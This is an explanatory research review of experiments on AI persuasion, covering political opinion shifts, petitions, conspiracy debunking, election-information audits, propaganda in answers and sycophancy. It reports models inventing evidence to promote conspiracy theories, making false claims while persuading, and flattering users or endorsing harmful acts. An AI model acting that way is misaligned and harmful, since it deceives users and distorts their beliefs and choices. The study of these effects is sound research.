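Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations on a scale of 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, the team's threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

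The changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower this figure:

| Change | Share of accurate claims before | Share of accurate claims after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), told to use facts | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, told to use facts, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, told to use facts, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Instructing the model to rely on evidence made its evidence worse. One plausible reason is that a model that has to supply 25 facts about rural bus subsidies runs out of ones it can state accurately.

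The team also looked at the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, which moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed with the statement. With these combinations, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation of a few minutes, and 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. Across the whole study, the average conversation contained fewer than six claims, about one of which was false.

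The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, says, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." When the team told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions. After the team accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive.

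Lies may be no less persuasive than the truth. In later experiments by some of the same researchers, people's suspicion that their conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false (a correlation of 0.05). If readers can't tell when claims are false, a persuader loses nothing by being careless with facts, and accuracy depends on whoever builds and runs the system.

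The results do not show that a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is inevitable. Training open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same. Some models in the later experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders.

### Against people who argue for a living

Comparing an AI system with skilled human persuaders is a harder test than comparing it with a control group. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. British participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI system.

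The human persuaders had several advantages. To find its tournament winners, the team had 1,154 people compete over four rounds and invited roughly the top tenth. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

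| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The highest of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments was still 4 points below the AI average, so the AI's lead didn't depend on a few weak persuaders lowering the human average. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

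Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The first of these figures is larger than the 4.6 in the table because it uses only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment, while the table averages the AI's results over three.)

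The gap closed when the team held the AI to about the same message length and speed as the debaters. Without those limits, the AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. With them, it did as well as the coached champion debaters, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better.

The limit cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned far more than it lowered their sense that the AI had understood them. Both results support information density as the explanation. The 25 extra claims added about 4 points of persuasion, or less than 0.2 each, so later claims probably add less than early ones. But the limit changed length, speed and content together, so this comparison alone can't separate their effects.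 Hackenburg and colleagues note that a long reply arriving instantly may also give people less chance to think of objections.

Part of the AI's lead came from the contest's rules, which slowed the human debaters. The platform blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign volunteer with a folder of prepared answers would be faster than these debaters. But people who use AI to win votes have no reason to slow it to human typing speed.

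### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Most people have thought more about who should be president than about bus subsidies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 race. Science in Poland reported that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. These shifts were about four times as large as the effect researchers had measured for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. About a third of the effect remained more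 than a month later.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day:

| Country | Chatbot argued for | Gain in share choosing that candidate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
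| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These gains look larger than they would against a neutral control group because they compare people who talked with one candidate's chatbot to people who talked with the rival's, which combines the effects of both chatbots. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points from before the conversation to after it, and support for Carney rose by 5.0.

The Canadian results give some support to the idea that facts are what persuade people. The chatbot arguing for Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and evidence, and by 2.5 when its instructions ruled them out. But the same restriction made no reliable difference to Carney's support, or to vote choice in Poland. Chen and colleagues add that forbidding a model to mention facts may simply make it worse at conversation.

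In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the models had instructions to stick to the truth (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested AI chatbots and video advertisements in the same experiment, because comparisons across studies can mislead when audiences may differ. After a conversation with one of four AI models, the share of Americans who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants was 20.3 percentage points higher than in a control group. After a video advertisement, it was 13.5 points higher. On the minimum wage, the effect was 13.6 points for AI and an estimated 5.9 for the advertisement. The team adapted that estimate from its own earlier study because a technical fault had replaced the advertisement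 with a blank page, so the direct comparison rests on one advertisement about one issue.

The chatbot also had more time than the advertisements, which lasted at most a minute. The typical conversation had seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot, which take two or three minutes to read, not counting the time the user spends typing. The result is therefore of little use to a campaign that can hold a voter's attention for only thirty seconds.

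In November 2025, the team tested newer models but did not compare them with an advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who supported the position it argued for by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. The models ranked in the same order on both issues. These figures can't be compared with the British ones because they measure how many people moved from opposition or indifference to support. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 on a 100-point scale can count as a convert.

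### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could persuade people to act, and not only to agree with a statement, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Working partly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, they had AI systems talk with 14,779 British adults, each about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign.

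In the first experiment, people who had talked with the AI about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had talked with it about something neutral. In the second, which used different persuasion strategies, the gap was 19.7 points. Participants in the first experiment also gave 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. In a test of effort, people could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money. Those who had discussed the petition clicked only 2.3 more times, and this difference was no longer significant when the team left out one petition about child poverty.

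The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. These figures are imprecise because there were so few cases. A rough 95% interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link is still possible.

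In the second experiment, instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Even the least effective strategy raised signing substantially, which suggests that getting people into the conversation matters more than what the AI does during it.

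An exploratory analysis may explain the mismatch. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but gained signatures mainly from people who did. Someone who has long disliked factory farming, for example, may only need to be given the link and asked to sign. In threshold models of crowds, sympathisers who have not yet acted can change the outcome, so a study that measures only opinions could miss an important effect. However, these correlations compare versions of the AI, so they don't show whether an individual whose opinion changed was more likely to act.

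The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers from AppcoUK, a firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children over seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

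That makes the AI more than three times as effective, but the difference was less than 15 pence per person, or about £225 across all 1,528 people who talked with the AI. People were also giving away money they had just received from the researchers, which may feel like less of a sacrifice than setting up a monthly payment. When the researchers offered them a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked with the AI did not give detectably more than the others.

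### Outside a paid survey

Participants in all these experiments were paid, and most had signed up on websites where people answer surveys for money. Many stayed longer than they had to, so they must have found the conversations at least tolerable. A referee quoted in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the published reviews of the voter study, objected that someone willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Voters at home can close the chat or hear opposing arguments soon afterwards.

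How far a conversation shifts people's views also depends on how strongly they hold them. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the issues for their first set of conversations partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for opinion to move in either direction. Lin and colleagues found shifts of only a few points on Harris and Trump, but more than ten on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue on which few voters there probably had a settled opinion. The largest effects in this research therefore apply mainly to questions people haven't thought much about, such as many ballot measures and local planning disputes. A chatbot could have more influence on these than on a presidential race.

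Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them seems to give people limited protection. The voters in the study by Lin and colleagues knew this, according to Nature Asia (2025), and the AI still shifted their views. Suspecting the AI of political bias may protect people more, since *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that people find a model less persuasive when they think it is politically biased.

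Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, in which case the effect should disappear long after the conversation. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from their first three experiments on experts to rate the issues again, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

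Some of the effect lasted ten months, which is good evidence that the AI changed real opinions, since few people would pretend to agree for that long out of politeness. But most of the change was gone by then. If a fifth of a country's adults had one such conversation and kept a shift of 1.9 points, average opinion would move by about 0.4 points, and less if rival chatbots argued the other way. A campaign could time its conversations for the week before a vote, when more of the effect would remain. People may also talk with the same chatbot every day for years, and none of these experiments shows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or weaken.

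The contests between AI and people took place in writing between strangers. Text suits a system that can produce 294 words in a second. In speech, both sides would have to talk at a pace the listener could follow, which might remove much of the AI's lead, given what happened when the researchers slowed it down. A canvasser at the door can also smile, or mention that her son goes to the same school. Earlier research gives only modest evidence that such things help persuade people. Video was slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, and sympathetic listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. However, none of these experiments tested the AI against someone the participant already knew well, such as a sister.

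## Do AI conversations leave people better or worse informed?

AI systems can change minds with true or false claims, so we can't tell from their persuasiveness alone whether people end up better informed. In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

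Influential theories in psychology hold that conspiracy beliefs meet deep needs and therefore resist evidence. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that earlier rebuttals had been too weak or too general. The AI tailored its rebuttals to each person. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a science news page.

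In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about errors in it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The 20% drop and its persistence were still present in the corrected data. More reassuringly, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

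Old conspiracy theories are easy to argue against because people have spent decades collecting evidence against them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with chatting about something unrelated. They also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than reading a list of the known facts did. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman, the AI argued less from evidence and more often advised people to wait for it.

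The later effects were mixed. When police found a second gunman on Trump's property two months later, people who had gone through the first debunking had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But debunking theories about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks afterwards. It also didn't reduce support for political violence, though that support was already so low that it had little room to fall.

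### The same method in reverse

In four other experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues instructed models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The researchers allowed the models to lie in every experiment except the third, where they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

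| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for, in points | Fall in belief when arguing against, in points | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

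True claims were not consistently more persuasive than false ones. OpenAI's safeguards also made no practical difference, since the standard GPT-4o promoted the conspiracy in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure.

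In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. Even so, people in the first two experiments rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and its information as newer to them, perhaps because the model agreed with something they already half believed. But when the team pooled conversations from all four experiments, the debunking model received higher ratings.

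Telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of promoting the theory by about two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In the British political conversations, by contrast, greater accuracy often came with less persuasion. The promoting effect shrank partly because the model did not argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it listed accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's.

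Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion raised belief by 11 to 12 points in the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. This suggests that checking facts may not be enough, because true claims can still mislead. For example, a model can truthfully report that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and leave the reader to conclude that it still does.

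Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 mostly didn't comply when told to promote conspiracy theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief in them fell by 14 points on average. Developers can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but Anthropic, Google and xAI had not done so with the models in the experiment.

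Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, the researchers told misled participants what had happened, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% sure about the spraying ended at 10%. But this correction came within minutes and answered exactly the claims each person had read. Outside an experiment, someone misled by a chatbot may never learn that they were misled.

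The fourth experiment also measured whether people intended to spread their beliefs, though not what they actually posted. Participants wrote a mock social-media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted the theory, the proportion who would post in favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may avoid posting a doubtful belief because they fear looking foolish. That would slow its spread in public, but they might still repeat it to friends.

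### Looking things up

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 British residents to research political topics, including immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less. On the team's measure, research improved knowledge by 0.26, and the two groups' gains differed by 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Given that interval, chatbots could be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

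In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the team told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, but this made no difference to what participants learned. The result is surprising given the large effects in persuasion experiments. Participants here had a research task and asked their own questions, which may have kept them focused on facts they could use.

In two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey (*AI chatbots and political learning*) found that people who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (*Search or Chat?*, 2026) had people research questions such as whether to ban bottled water, and found no significant difference between chatbot and search users in how many new arguments they could list or how well they reasoned. With only 194 participants,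 though, the study would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations.

In experiments by Melumad and Yun with 10,462 participants in total, however, people gained shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web searches, according to Yu and Karatoprak Ersen. This is compatible with the British result, because someone can learn to recognise a true statement about prison sentences without being able to explain why it is true.

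*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* includes an experiment with 922 people in the United States and India. Those who got their news through GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at telling true information from false. In the accompanying audit, GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News.

Ash, Galletta and Opocher found nearly the reverse with BallotBot, a chatbot they built on California's official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot measures. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than people who used the guide in its ordinary digital form. One obvious difference between the two studies, among many, is that BallotBot had a reliable document to draw on.

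AI answers can also lead people to read more news. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), readers searched a *Washington Post* archive, and some saw an AI answer above the usual results. Those readers consumed the equivalent of 1.14 items on widely read topics, compared with 0.68 without the AI answer, and 1.34 on less popular topics, compared with 0.69. These figures count the AI answers themselves, and they measure how much people read, not how much they learned.

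### Grading the answers

These experiments mostly used topics with plenty of reliable information. Auditors have tested chatbots on harder questions, but they grade the answers and don't measure what readers believe afterwards.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers. The most common problems were with sourcing, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. These affected 31% of all answers, including 72% of Gemini's and less than 25% of each other assistant's. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, Gemini produced about 58% of those with sourcing problems.

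A bad citation does not always leave the reader with a false belief, so the 45% figure doesn't measure how many people were misinformed. The assistants were also improving. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the share of answers to BBC-specific questions that had significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC test to 37%.

By 2026 the best chatbots could answer questions about news only a few hours old. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February, using 2,100 questions based on same-day reports from six regional BBC News services. The best systems chose the right answer from five options more than 90% of the time, but their accuracy dropped by 11–13% when they had to answer without options, as they do for real users.

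Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, judged chatbots more harshly after putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also counted 90% of these answers as failures on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure combines factual errors with judgements on which reasonable people may differ. Anthropic said that it would welcome a chance to review the data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

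An error about a voter registration deadline could do more direct harm than one about foreign policy. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten American states. The researchers worked for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and ran the test in June, five months before the midterm elections.

| Quality of the answer | English | Spanish |
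|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

Most of the remaining answers were accurate but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. With 150 questions per model, the margin of error for those four is about 8 points either way, so the results don't reliably rank them. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

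The same models did much better on well-known falsehoods. The team asked leading questions that assumed, for example, that noncitizens were voting illegally or that officials had tampered with the voter rolls. No model endorsed the false claim in more than 4% of its English answers. Journalists have written at length about such allegations, whereas the rule for returning a postal ballot may appear on a single county web page. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that such rules differ between thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election.

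Chatbots have probably improved at answering election questions too. In 2024, experts who tested earlier models rated about half of the models' election answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows. The two audits used different questions and grading, so they don't give an exact rate of improvement. States United also describes the platforms it tested in 2026 as more accurate, but criticises them for incomplete answers and for relying on crowdsourced websites.

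In the AP-NORC poll, 12% of American adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to find out how to vote. If each asked one question and 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong, about 1.4% of adults would get a misleading answer. The figure could be lower, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, and some voters will check elsewhere. It could also be higher, because people usually ask more than one question.

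The audit has other limits. The team asked each question once, reached five of the six models through developer interfaces that may lack the safeguards of the public apps, and did not run the same questions through a search engine. Each conversation also began with no user history. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes ongoing MIT research into how election answers differ from person to person. The researchers say it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

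### How propaganda reaches an answer

A false story can enter a chatbot's answer through training data or web search. A claim that appears on many websites may end up in a model's training data and influence what it writes. A chatbot with web search can also base its answer on pages it looks up after receiving a question, so it can repeat a false story published only hours earlier.

Both routes work best where reliable information is scarce, a situation that researchers call a data void. Suppose fifty websites falsely report that the mayor of a small Latvian town has fled with the town's money, and the only denial is a notice in Latvian on the town's site. A chatbot that searches in English will mostly find the false story. The same problem can arise the morning after a disaster, when reporters have not yet checked the rumours.

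In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested how six AI chatbots handled false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about 15 such stories, all from the previous eight months. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

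They also failed less often than traditional search engines, even though NPR judged search engines leniently. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. One good link among nine bad ones was enough to pass, though a real reader would still have had to pick that link. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the search engines, and Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk the stories.

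The sources chatbots used may partly explain why they sometimes failed to debunk false stories. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Meta AI attributed a false report about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, when the report came from a video impersonating the magazine. It said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

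Google disputed the method, telling NPR that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that such questions are rare. Microsoft said it grounds its answers in search results and encourages users to check the sources. The failed searches that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary. Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed, and Meta described protections at every stage of development. Google has a point about rarity, because 30 questions written around propaganda can't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

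Ten leading chatbots did worse in an earlier NewsGuard test, repeating false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year before, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The later test used different questions and scoring, so its better result does not show that chatbots have improved.

Slanted sources can change people's opinions when they do make it into an AI's answers. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, researchers varied whether AI search answers contained information for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The slant strongly affected people's attitudes, but less so among those who already knew of the system. This fits the persuasion experiments. Data voids are also more likely on unfamiliar subjects.

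### What people would have read instead

Chatbots are generally accurate on subjects that many reliable writers have covered, including famous conspiracy theories. They are less accurate on local rules and obscure claims, and in Spanish. The amount of good reporting on a story seems to matter more than its age, since the best systems did well on BBC stories from the same day. Accuracy also depends on the model. GPT-5.5 answered 82% of voting questions fully and accurately in Spanish, a higher share than four of its rivals achieved in English.

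Whether a chatbot leaves someone better informed also depends on what it replaces. Experiments suggest that using a chatbot instead of a web search makes little difference to basic knowledge, and that asking a chatbot is better than looking nothing up. But most voters have never relied mainly on search. In Luettgau and colleagues' survey after the 2024 British election, 54% of people had got political information from television in the previous four weeks, 29% from internet search and 9% from chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May 2026 survey in which 68% of American voters expected to use news articles to learn about candidates, while 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots.

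None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a newspaper or a television bulletin, so we don't know what happens to people who give those up. The comparison is easier for voting rules. Asking a chatbot adds a risk of error for a voter who would otherwise have read the county's own election page, unless she follows a link back to that page. But it will probably help someone who would otherwise have relied on a half-remembered deadline from the last election.

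## What happens when a chatbot keeps agreeing with its user?

A chatbot can mislead a user with true claims by picking the facts that suit what the user already thinks. It can do this without a propagandist's instructions, because language models acquire this kind of sycophancy during ordinary training.

### Where the agreement comes from

During post-training, developers usually refine a chatbot with human ratings. People compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices and score answers, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If the raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree with its users.

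Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, compared pairs of answers on 23 features to find which ones predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. People also favoured truthful answers, so their choices encouraged the model both to agree with users and to be truthful.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that even a slight preference for agreement among raters can have a large effect on a model's answers. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β is how hard the developers push for high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction in 55 of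 every 100 comparisons. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^β. With the same rater preference throughout, the model then agrees 23% of the time when β is 1, 41% when it is 5 and 65% when it is 10. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 7% when β is 10, because it writes few agreeing answers for training to promote.

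How much raters like agreement depends on who they are and what they are rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human preferences. In the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In a dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the agreement was with users who were right. But when users of Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points.

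Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human ratings don't consistently reward flattery. Ratings may still contribute to the problem, since Shapira and colleagues' mechanism requires only a weak preference. But the finding suggests looking for other causes too. One is what the chatbot knows about its user. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Long conversations can have a similar effect, according to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*.

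In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the scores used in training, which it believes helped to weaken the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it liked it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

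### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

People also ask chatbots whether they have behaved well, and they can't look up the answer in a reference book. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum's users had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

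Among replies that clearly took a side on statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, 47% endorsed the act. The typical model took a clear side on about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful act in ten.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system over eight rounds. The table shows the difference between those who received agreement and those who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

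| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about invented ones. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

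People gave higher ratings to replies that agreed with them, trusted the source of those replies more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Many described the AI as fair or objective when it had only echoed their views. People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them no less.

We can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery, because the comparison group talked to an AI that disapproved of them. Some of the difference may have come from that group feeling chastened. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral AI, but people tended to read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral AI in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI were no more inclined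 to blame the other person, and no worse at seeing that person's side, than those who had talked to the neutral one.

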